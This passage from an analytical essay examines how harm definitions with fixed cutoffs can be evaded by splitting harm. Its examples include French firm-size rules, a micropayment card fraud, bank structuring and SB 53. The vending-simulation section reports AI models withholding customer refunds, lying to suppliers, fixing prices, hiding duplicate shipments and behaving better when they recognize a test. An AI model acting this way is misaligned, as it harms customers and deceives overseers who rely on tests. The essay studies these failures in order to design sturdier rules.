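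| Acts can be wrong as a set (Parfit in 1984, Spiekermann) | Not for single acts | Yes, if the agent does the other acts or expects others to do them |
| Complaints count one at a time (Scanlon) | Only against a much stronger complaint | Yes, unless it meets someone's more serious need |
| Only relevant claims add up (Voorhoeve) | Only against a much stronger claim | Yes, unless a much stronger claim is on the other side |
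| Risks count by each person's prospects (Frick) | For risks that also benefit the people who bear them | Yes, if the victims get nothing in return |

Neither Scanlon's nor Voorhoeve's position on small harms supports the billing rule. Both let a serious claim defeat trivial ones, but they still count a trivial loss when no serious claim opposes it. A viewer's 15 minutes of football can't outweigh Jones's agony, but it would still be wrong to interrupt the match for no reason. The billing rule always counts a $1 loss as zero, even when the only thing weighed against it is the owner's wish for more money.

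To follow Scanlon or Voorhoeve, a designer would have to replace the fixed cutoff with a comparison. The rule would measure each person's loss over the whole plan and disregard it only if preventing it would leave someone else with a far greater loss. A hospital system could make thousands of patients wait two minutes while it dealt with a cardiac arrest, but the billing agent couldn't take a dollar from anyone.

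Intention also matters. People who divide a harm on purpose have treated the pieces as one plan, so they have little reason to expect others to judge each piece separately. This is a good reason to blame a person, but it applies less clearly to software that arrives at small charges by comparing scores. A rule for such software would have to be based on the whole plan's effect on people, whether or not anything in the software resembles an intention to evade the rule.

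## Evidence that people and AI systems exploit cutoffs

A definition can reward splitting harm even if nobody takes advantage of it. Whether anyone does depends on three claims about behavior: that people and firms gather just below a known cutoff, that small thefts from many victims succeed because few victims complain, and that an AI system will find such a plan on its own. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a firm that stays just under a size limit may be harming nobody, and a gang that steals small sums may not know of any cutoff.

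### Firms that stop at 49 employees

In France, many labor laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In the 1990s and 2000s, for example, a firm of that size had to set up a works council and share profits with its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these laws from their effect on firm sizes.

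They started from a 1978 model by the economist Robert Lucas, in which people differ in managerial talent and the more talented run larger firms. Without the laws, the number of firms should fall smoothly as firm size increases. The laws create a bulge just below 50 employees and a gap just above, because some owners who would otherwise employ a few more people stop at 49.

The width of the gap helps reveal the cost. Suppose each extra worker would add $5,000 a year to a firm's profit until the firm reaches its best size, n, and that crossing the limit costs the owner $30,000 a year. The owner stays at 49 if

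5,000 × (n − 49) < 30,000

which means that n is below 55. Firms that would have had 50 to 54 employees are therefore missing from the data. An economist who sees that gap, and knows what a worker adds to profit, can work backward to a cost of about $30,000.

Garicano and colleagues used data on all firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. In an earlier version of the paper, which used data from 2002 to 2007, they estimated that the economy lost less than 1 percent of GDP if wages can adjust and more than 5 percent if they can't fall. In both cases, workers lost the most and small firms gained. These estimates cover the total effect of the laws, including the burden on firms above the limit, so they don't show how much harm came from firms stopping at 49 employees.

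The bulge in the number of firms at the legal limit is good evidence that people respond to a cutoff when they know where it is, because it is hard to think of another reason for firms to prefer 49 employees to 50. Bank customers who divide cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit respond in the same way. The evidence on firms also comes from real behavior, whereas Basak and Shapiro's result about traders with a value-at-risk limit comes from a model.

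But firm sizes alone don't show how owners stay below the limit. An owner might turn down work, hire people through an agency or divide one business into two companies of 49, and only the last of these is splitting. The limit also mainly affects firms that would otherwise be slightly above it. A firm that would do best with 500 employees gives up far too much by shrinking to 49, and running eleven separate companies is expensive. The billing agent, however, can divide a theft of any size into charges below its $10 cutoff with almost no effort.

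### Small charges to a million cards

In June 2010 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked a court to stop a fraud that closely resembles the billing agent's. According to CRN's *FTC Cracks Down On Micropayment Credit Card Scam*, a gang had charged 1.35 million stolen card numbers a total of $9.5 million over four years. The charges ranged from 25 cents to $9, and the gang usually charged each card only once. American Banker's *FTC Halts $10 Million International Micropayment Card Scam* reports a total of more than $10 million, in charges of 20 cents to $10.

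Spread over 1.35 million cards, $9.5 million is an average of about $7 per card, near the top of the range. The gang apparently didn't make its charges as small as possible. It may have looked for the largest sum that most people would let pass, as an optimizer would, though the average alone can't show that.

The gang also divided the money on the receiving side. It set up 16 sham companies with names resembling those of real firms and opened more than 100 merchant accounts for them. On average, each account took in no more than about $95,000 over four years. A card processor that watched one merchant at a time would have seen what looked like a small business with low sales.

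Finextra, citing the FTC's complaint, reported that most victims either didn't notice the charge or didn't try to get the money back because the sum was so small. Even if a tenth of them had recovered their money, the gang would have kept about $8.5 million. Charges also went unchallenged because the gang was hard to reach. ExecutiveGov reported that people who called the telephone numbers on their bills found them disconnected or left messages that nobody returned.

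The case shows that a theft spread over more than a million people can last for years. It doesn't show how often such thefts succeed, because frauds that victims report in the first week are less likely to make the news. It also provides no comparison between small and large charges under the same conditions.

### Unpaid refunds in a simulated business

Evidence about AI systems comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers email, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. Some customers email to complain about faulty products and ask for refunds. Each refund is only a few dollars, and customers have little power to insist on one.

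Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 ignored these requests and listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies in its review of the year. Claude World, an unofficial site that quotes Andon Labs' findings, reports that the model estimated this had saved hundreds of dollars. The model therefore added up the small sums when counting its gains, although each customer lost very little. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to increase its balance.

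In a competitive version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location, and each tries to make the most money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 over six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing effort and carried no clear penalty. The models could report problems to a simulated management, but every report received the same automated reply and nobody intervened.

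Opus 5 withheld payments because each one looked like a pure cost, but the savings were small compared with the rest of the business. It paid about $108 less per run than GPT-5.6 Sol, which still won the competition.

The method of withholding also matters to anyone trying to detect this behavior. Opus 4.6 had sometimes promised refunds and not sent them, which is a lie that an auditor can find in the record. Opus 5 made no such promises, according to the Japanese-language site TechFeed, and simply didn't pay. Five days before Andon Labs published these results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings about customers could be true, because an unanswered email contains no false statement. (Opus 5 did lie to suppliers, however, by inventing rival quotes.)

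Newer models vary. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times and never took part in it, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. But Opus 5.5 still refused refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

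| Model | Conduct that Andon Labs observed | Average balance when run alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paid almost no refunds | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | Refused most refunds | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid $655 in refunds over six competitive runs | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused refunds but rejected price-fixing | $9,235 |

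Models that behaved worse did not consistently earn more. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and did not lie, so misconduct wasn't necessary for a high score. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that dropped its predecessors' deceptive tactics and earned less than they did. The models differ in too many other ways for either comparison to show how honesty affects earnings.

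These results show that some models will impose many small losses on people when no penalty is apparent. That is enough to make a rule like the billing agent's dangerous, because the rule removes the penalty for every small loss. None of the results shows an AI system splitting a harm to get below a stated cutoff. The simulation's rules contain no cutoff, and the losses were small because vending machine purchases are cheap, not because the model split them.

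A stronger test would give the same model a stated cutoff of $10 in some runs, $20 in others and none in the rest. If its charges clustered at $9.99 in the $10 runs and at $19.99 in the $20 runs, with no such cluster in the runs without a cutoff, the model would be responding to the cutoff itself. The same reasoning identifies the French bulge at 49 employees.

Of Andon Labs' work, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) comes closest to finding a cutoff of this kind. Claude Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depended on how easy an act was to detect rather than how much harm it would do. If so, the model was applying a cutoff of its own. But when Fable 5 didn't pay customers, it gave a simpler reason, that they were only part of a simulation.

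As that remark suggests, models may recognize that they are being tested, which is a general weakness of the evidence. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the vending test, remembered details from a paper about it and treated customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th. A model that knows its customers are imaginary may treat them worse than it would treat real people, or better because it expects to be graded.

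There is some evidence for the second possibility. peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the model on a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behavior. The same mention lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the results very tentative, and they cover a single task. If they hold up, good behavior in a test that models can recognize will be weak evidence about how the newest models treat real customers.

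### Losses shared between a platform and its sellers

One agent caused all the losses in the vending test, but harm can also be divided among several firms without any of them planning it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which an AI shopping agent chooses products for consumers. A platform sets the order in which the agent sees six sellers' products, and the sellers write the descriptions and can pay for a better position.

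The shopping agent is a formula with built-in biases, such as a preference for products near the top of the list. Affonso based the size of these biases on measurements of real language models. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, picked a product from the top half of a list 77 percent of the time. The platform and the sellers are simple learning programs that repeat whatever has earned them the most. They never communicate with each other and are given no information about the agent's biases.

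Affonso ran the market 100 times for 20,000 rounds each and measured consumer surplus, defined as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns from experience | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learn, consumers gain. Better sellers have higher profit margins and can spend more on their descriptions, so the agent's susceptibility to persuasive descriptions leads it to better products. When the platform also learns, it sells the top positions because that earns it more, and sellers of poor products can buy them. The lowest-quality seller's share of sales rises from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

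An authority that assessed each firm or group of firms separately would underestimate the loss. Adding the separate effects of the platform and the sellers gives a loss of 27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4 percent, less than half the true figure. If the authority counted only harms and ignored the sellers' benefit, its figure would be 27 percent, still ten points too low. No method of measuring the effects separately can recover the combined loss, just as testing two drugs separately cannot show that they are fatal only in combination.

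Affonso also fixed the platform's behavior and varied how much weight its ranking gave to payments. The sellers' tactics raised consumer surplus by 7 to 9 percent at every tested weight up to two-thirds, but cut it by 69 percent when the ranking depended on payments alone. The effect reverses somewhere between the two highest weights tested, which is a tipping point in the simulated market, not a cutoff in anyone's definition of harm.

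In the simulation, ordinary profit-seeking is enough to cause a loss that nobody intended and no single firm accounts for. The size of the loss depends on the biases that Affonso built in, and the effect disappears without them. Those biases were measured in models that are now several generations old, so the 37 percent figure is not a forecast for shoppers who use current models. The simulated firms also had no rule to evade, so the result is relevant to choosing a unit of assessment but is not evidence about whether firms seek out cutoffs.

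### When small pieces do not add up

Many writers expect small harms from AI to accumulate unnoticed. Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, argues that a hundred acts of manipulation by an algorithm can shape a person's decisions, even though a single act may be harmless. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe an assistant that keeps reassuring a user that other people can't be trusted. Each answer might pass a safety check while the conversations together narrow the user's views. Li, Jiang and Liu present this as a possibility to investigate, without evidence that it happens.

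Repeated persuasion may fail to build up in this way, because opinions can drift back between conversations. Suppose each week's conversations move a person's opinion by d points on a 100-point scale, and a fraction r of the accumulated change survives until the next week. The total then approaches

d / (1 − r)

and never exceeds it. With d = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the total is 0.5 after one week, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it stays below 1 however long the conversations continue. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why repetition need not produce a large effect. Stolen money is different, since a customer who loses $1 a day doesn't get half of it back each week.

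This difference helps identify which of the predicted harms are most likely to accumulate. Lu also argues that one collection of personal data may reveal little about someone while a hundred reveal a great deal. That claim is more plausible than the one about manipulation, because a company can keep data indefinitely and combine it later.

A weak effect on opinion could matter if it reached enough people. If an assistant with 100 million users changed the minds of 1 percent of them, those million people could decide a close vote.

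Splitting can also be expensive for whoever does it. A French owner who stops at 49 employees gives up the profit from a larger firm, and the card gang needed more than a million stolen card numbers and a hundred merchant accounts. To take $1 million, a billing agent that pays 30 cents to process each charge would pay $12 in fees if it charged 40 people $25,000 each, but $300,000 if it charged a million people $1 each.

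Spreading a theft over more people also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of complaints. If 40 people lose $25,000 each, all of them will presumably complain. If one million people lose $1 each and only one in 1,000 complains, the company still receives 1,000 complaints, 25 times as many. The small charges are safer for the agent only if whoever reads the complaints treats each one as a separate dispute over a dollar.

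## Rules that add the pieces back together

A fixed cutoff fails when the number of pieces can grow. Cryptographers avoid this with a standard of "negligible" risk that still holds when an attacker tries many times. Privacy researchers and engineers use a harm budget, a limit on the running total of harm or risk. Lawmakers and auditors usually require someone to look at related pieces together.

### Risks that stay negligible

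A lucky attacker can guess any secret key, so cryptographers have to accept some risk. They can't simply ignore every attack with a 1 in a million chance of success, because an attacker who tried ten million times would almost certainly get in. Instead, they relate the risk to a number n that the designer can increase, such as the length of the key in bits. A probability μ(n) is negligible if, for every polynomial p (such as n² or n¹⁰⁰),

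μ(n) < 1/p(n) for all large enough n

The probability 2⁻ⁿ is negligible by this definition, but 1/n³ is not.

Now suppose the attacker makes q(n) attempts, where q is also a polynomial. The chance that at least one succeeds is at most q(n) × μ(n). For any polynomial p, the product p × q is a polynomial too, so μ(n) is below 1/(p(n) × q(n)) once n is large enough. Multiplying both sides by q(n) gives

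q(n) × μ(n) < 1/p(n)

The total risk is therefore also negligible. For example, a trillion guesses at a 128-bit key have a combined chance of about 3 in 10²⁷ of finding it.

This works only if all the attempts share the same negligible bound. Suppose attempt i succeeds with probability 2^(i−n), for i from 1 to n. For any fixed i, that probability becomes negligible as n grows, yet attempt n is certain to succeed. Someone who approved each attempt because its risk was negligible would approve the whole series.

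The definition also applies only when n is large enough, so cryptographers have to calculate separately how safe a 128-bit key is. The designer also needs something to increase, like key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys with almost no extra computation for the user, but a carmaker has no comparable way to make crashes rarer.

### Adding up losses of privacy

When a hospital publishes statistics about its patients, each figure may reveal a little about every one of them. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts a number on this loss. The hospital adds random noise to each answer so that one patient's record hardly affects what comes out. An answer has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every possible result,

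Pr(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without her record)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. At ε = 0.1, her record can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

If the hospital answers 100 questions at ε = 0.1, the ratios multiply, so the exponents add up to at most 10. This limit holds even if the person asking chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. But a total of 10 allows a ratio as high as e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is very weak protection.

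The sum assumes that every answer leans as far as possible toward revealing the same patient. Because the noise is random, that is very unlikely. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010 that k answers have a total loss of at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

if one accepts a small extra probability δ′ that the limit fails. With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is about 5.26 and the second about 1.05, for a total of about 6.3.

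| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced theorem, δ′ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

Both limits are valid, so the hospital can use whichever is lower. Below 35 answers, that is simple addition.

Splitting does lower the advanced limit. If the hospital replaces one answer at ε = 10 with 10,000 answers at ε = 0.001, simple addition still gives 10, but the advanced theorem gives about 0.54. The 10,000 answers do reveal much less, because with the usual kind of noise, even their average is 100 times as noisy as the single answer would have been.

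The method needs a log of everything the hospital releases and everything other institutions release about the same patients. Also, its limit of ε applies to a single record, so if five members of a family are in the database, the limit for a fact about the whole family is 5ε.

### Dividing a total risk

An engineer who can estimate the risk of each step can set a limit for the whole plan and divide it among the steps. The chance that at least one of several accidents happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. A 5 percent limit divided equally among 25 steps therefore allows each step a 0.2 percent risk.

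This holds whether or not the risks are independent. The true total is about 4.9 percent if they are independent, but only 0.2 percent if they all come from one faulty sensor that would ruin every step at once. In the second case, the engineer has been far stricter than necessary.

The engineer has to fix the total risk before the agent chooses its steps. If the agent could divide each of its 25 steps into ten pieces and was allowed 0.2 percent for each piece, it could run a total risk of up to 50 percent. If the ten pieces share the step's original 0.2 percent, dividing the step does not raise the total risk allowed.

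Dividing the allowed risk equally among steps is often wasteful. In 2008 Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published a method for planning a vehicle's path that moves allowed risk from steps that don't need it to steps that do. If the total limit is 5 percent and 24 routine steps need only 0.05 percent each, they use 1.2 percent together and leave 3.8 percent for one difficult step.

A limit on total harm also depends on accurate records. Bengio and colleagues, whose guardrails limited the risk of each action, point out that an agent might seek out situations in which harm occurs but the system doesn't record it. A running total would miss that harm.

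### Cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under the regulation in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 in one business day. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, a bank must add up transactions at all its branches. Deposits made at night or on a weekend count toward the next business day.

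The rule still leaves gaps. A customer who deposits $9,900 every business day deposits almost $2.5 million a year without reaching the cutoff. Another could deposit $9,000 at each of ten banks on the same day and also stay under it, since each bank adds up only its own transactions.

Both customers commit a separate offense, structuring, if they are trying to avoid a report. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) forbids structuring transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The offense has no minimum amount, and the transactions can be spread over any number of days or banks.

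Other cash rules use different periods. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a business that receives cash for one sale or several related ones to add up the payments over 12 months. For cash carried across the border, the period is one calendar day, according to BankersOnline's *Part 1010*, but if the purpose is to evade the report, it becomes "one or more days," with no upper limit.

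### Projects, overcharges and accounts

European law requires developers to assess the environmental effects of large projects, which gives them a reason to divide a project into small ones. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which had required an assessment of peat extraction only for areas of 50 hectares or more. Under that rule, ten neighboring sites of 49 hectares each could have avoided assessment. The court held that a country may not rely on size alone if this lets projects escape assessment when their combined effects are likely to be significant. In 2008 it applied the same reasoning to Madrid's ring road, which the city was rebuilding as a set of separate projects.

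A year later, the court considered a power line between Italy and Austria. Only about 7 kilometers of it lay in Austria, and the cutoff for requiring an assessment was 15 kilometers. The court ruled that Austria still had to require one because the whole line exceeded the cutoff.

The court's approach doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but someone has to decide which works to assess together. Under EU rules, authorities must now consider a project along with others that already exist or have approval. This rule is easier to apply to the tenth peat site than to the first, whose owner may know nothing about the other nine.

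American consumer law adds up harm across people. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC said that a business practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The agency said it was not concerned with trivial harms, but a footnote added that an injury may be substantial "if it does a small harm to a large number of people" or if it creates a significant risk of concrete harm.

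The FTC used this standard against Orkin, a pest-control company that had raised the annual fees on about 200,000 contracts after promising never to do so. The increases brought in more than $7 million over four years, or roughly $35 per contract. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the total injury was substantial.

The billing agent's $1 charges would clearly fail the FTC's test. But the test gives no figure for "small" or "large," so a designer can't simply program it into an AI system. Someone has to judge each practice, usually after it has begun.

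An error in a company's accounts is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. International auditing standards require auditors to judge whether uncorrected errors are material, both separately and together. Auditors must also plan their work around a figure below the material amount, to leave room for errors nobody finds.

Even so, auditors may set a "clearly trivial" amount and leave errors below it off their list. If that amount is $50,000 and an error of $1 million would be material, 30 errors of $40,000 would go unlisted even though they total $1.2 million. Under the standards, errors are clearly trivial only if they would be inconsequential even in total, so $50,000 would have been too high. But auditors usually choose the amount before they know how many errors there are.

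Errors can also build up over the years. In 2006 the staff of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission discussed a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. Some auditors counted only the latest year's $20 error. Others compared the balance sheet with the correct figure and found a $100 error. The second method has a fixed baseline, so it catches the slow buildup. But if the company removes the whole $100 in year six, the balance sheet becomes correct and that year's profit is $100 too high, which only the first method catches. The staff told companies to use both methods.

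### A single incident

The enacted text of California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" by counting only deaths, injuries and property losses "arising from a single incident," so it doesn't add up harm across incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

An earlier draft was broader in this respect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that the July version covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct," although it required more than 100 casualties instead of more than 50. If an unsupervised frontier model stole $2 from each of 600 million people, that would plainly be one scheme, but less clearly one incident, because the law doesn't define "incident." In September the committee listed narrower definitions among the changes made to address opposition, but it gave no specific reason for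 dropping "scheme, or course of conduct."

Lawyers also disagree about how to read the final wording. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* applies "single incident" only to property damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) applies it to deaths and injuries too, which fits the text better. The law's list of dangerous conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon, describes what the model does in the "single incident." If deaths didn't have to arise from such an incident, they wouldn't have to involve any conduct on the list either, and the definition would be very broad.

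Other states have adopted the same wording. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York replaced its own definition of "critical harm" with California's in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a federal discussion draft leaves out the single-incident requirement.

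SB 53 does add the computing power used to modify a model to the power used to train it, and a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates. A company therefore can't avoid the law's main duties by splitting up its training runs or its business.

SB 53 also covers some smaller harms. Developers must report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes a death or injury, and from 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed. But a slow fraud by a model that remained under its user's control might never appear in those summaries. It would still be illegal under fraud law, but SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to plan for it.

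### What adding up costs

A rule that adds up harm has to define who counts as one actor. Under guidance from FinCEN (2012), the U.S. Treasury's financial crimes agency, banks normally presume that separately incorporated businesses with the same owner are independent. But a bank must add up the businesses' cash transactions if it finds that they aren't independent, for example because they share staff and premises or pay each other's bills. Defining one actor is harder with AI systems because they are easy to copy. If each copy of an agent is allowed to do $1,000 of harm, an operator with 1,000 copies is allowed to do $1 million. Giving the operator a single limit for all its copies prevents this, but one careless copy can then use up the allowance the others need.

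The running total also has to reset at some point, or any agent that runs long enough will use up its budget. Turner's total reset with each epoch, and the bank rule's resets each day. But harm can then build up across resets. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues found this weakness in the privacy system on Apple's Mac computers. Each piece of data a computer sent carried a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, but the total could reach 16 a day. Because the budget was renewed daily, the permitted loss could reach 480 over a month.

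One alternative is a budget that never restarts but gives each step a smaller share than the last, so it never quite runs out. If step t may use 3.03 percent divided by t², the total stays below 5 percent however many steps there are. But the allowance falls to 0.03 percent by step 10 and to about 3 in 100 million by step 1,000. Forcing an agent to stop can also cause harm, as it would with a hospital's scheduling system.

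People who need the results may therefore set a very large budget. The U.S. Census Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 census data used to draw voting districts. The factor e^19.61 is more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee is weak. However, the guarantee describes a worst case, and the actual protection may be much better.

Adding up small harms also adds up the errors in estimating them. Suppose a company estimates how much a software change cost each of its 10 million customers. The change cost them nothing, but each estimate is too high or too low by about $1. If the company counts only losses, as the formal definitions of harm do, it will find about $4 million of harm that never happened. If it subtracts apparent gains from apparent losses, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically within about $3,000 of zero. The company could then detect a real loss of one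 cent per customer, which would total $100,000. But this method hides harm when some customers gain at others' expense, and it fails if the estimates all err in the same direction.

Strict limits can also forbid nearly everything. To be 95 percent confident that a step's risk is below 0.2 percent, an engineer needs about 1,500 trials without an accident. For a risk of one in a million, the number is about 3 million. Bengio and colleagues describe a related tradeoff, in which being more certain that an estimate isn't too low generally requires making it more pessimistic. If a system blocks every action it can't prove safe, dividing a fixed total risk among more steps makes it block more of them.

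Finally, somebody has to read the records. American banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to figures cited by the law firm Orrick (2026). Orrick also cites a 2024 finding by government auditors that law enforcement had looked at only 5.4 percent of such reports. The $10,000 cutoff dates from the 1970s, when that sum was worth roughly $80,000 in today's money. In a letter published by the House Financial Services Committee (2026), lawmakers called the filing cutoffs outdated, and a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3017* (2025), would raise the cutoff for cash reports to $30,000. That would greatly reduce paperwork but triple the amount of cash a customer could deposit each day without a report.

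### Why some rules look to intent

Most small pieces are innocent. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday may just have sales of $9,000 a week. If a bank added up each customer's cash deposits with no time limit, it would catch every structured deposit, but it would also eventually report every shopkeeper. A rule based on intent lets lawmakers keep a cutoff for ordinary customers and still punish people who split their deposits to stay under it. Those people also can't avoid the rule by waiting for a set period to end or keeping their total below a set amount.

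The drawback is that prosecutors have to prove what someone was thinking. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and learned that a large cash payment would trigger a report. He went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was a crime. Congress removed the requirement to prove this knowledge later the same year.

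The offense of splitting up deposits to avoid bank reports can catch people who have nothing to hide. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa. She had kept her deposits under $10,000 because she thought it saved the bank paperwork. The government never charged her with a crime and eventually returned the money. A 2019 law now restricts such seizures to money that comes from an illegal source or that someone split up to hide another crime.

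Intent is even harder to establish for software that set its charges by comparing scores. Investigators could instead move the cutoff and see whether the charges change with it, as in the experiment suggested for the vending models. If they do, the cutoff explains the size of the charges, but this doesn't settle whether the software intended anything. The test works only if investigators can run the system again, so rules for AI systems will usually work better if they count effects, as the European court and the FTC do.

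### A test for any definition

A designer can check a definition for these weaknesses before anyone uses it:

1. Choose one undivided harm, such as taking $25,000 from each of 40 people, and record the definition's verdict.
2. Split the same harm over time, then over probability and then over persons, and record the verdict on each version.
3. Explain every difference between the verdicts.

A good explanation points to a difference in the harm or its justification. For example, the victims may lose less, or they may have agreed to the risk in return for some benefit. If the only explanation is that a piece fell below a cutoff, outside a period or into another unit of assessment, an optimizer can exploit the definition.

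The table shows what happens when someone splits a harm that each rule would count if it were whole. The second rule, a possible repair, limits the billing agent to $10,000 of expected customer losses per month, added up over all customers and all copies of the agent.

| Rule | Split over time | Split over probability | Split over persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 cutoff per charge | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
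| $10,000 monthly harm budget | Misses it if spread over enough months | Counts it | Counts it |
| FTC's 1980 statement | Counts it if it is one practice | Counts it if the risk is significant | Counts it |
| SB 53's "catastrophic risk" | Misses it if no single incident is large enough | Misses it if no single risk is material | Misses it if deaths become many minor injuries |

The repaired billing rule blocks all three of the agent's original plans. But the agent could still take the full $1,000,000 over eight years and four months, at $10,000 a month. The same 40 people would lose the same $25,000 each, so the delay doesn't justify ruling that no violation occurred. The designer could add a lifetime limit, or have a person review the losses before each renewal.

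Some differences do pass the test. Spreading the theft over a million people does about 28 percent less harm if each of them has $50,000, so a definition could defensibly count that much less, but the $10 cutoff counts no harm at all. For SB 53, one could argue that many minor injuries don't amount to a catastrophe, but it is harder to explain why ten incidents with 50 deaths each don't.

The designer should also run the test in reverse, by combining several harms to see whether the verdict becomes more lenient. A count of incidents would fail, and so would a cap on penalties. A proportional measure resists both splitting and combining when harms add up, but it fails for two drug doses that are fatal only together. Judged separately, each dose counts as zero harm, even though the two together kill the patient.

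People testing a rule will mostly try the ways of dividing harm that occur to them, such as equal charges or regular intervals. A designer can also have an AI system search a simulation for the division that most reduces the harm the rule finds, since an optimizer would search for the same thing once the rule was in use.
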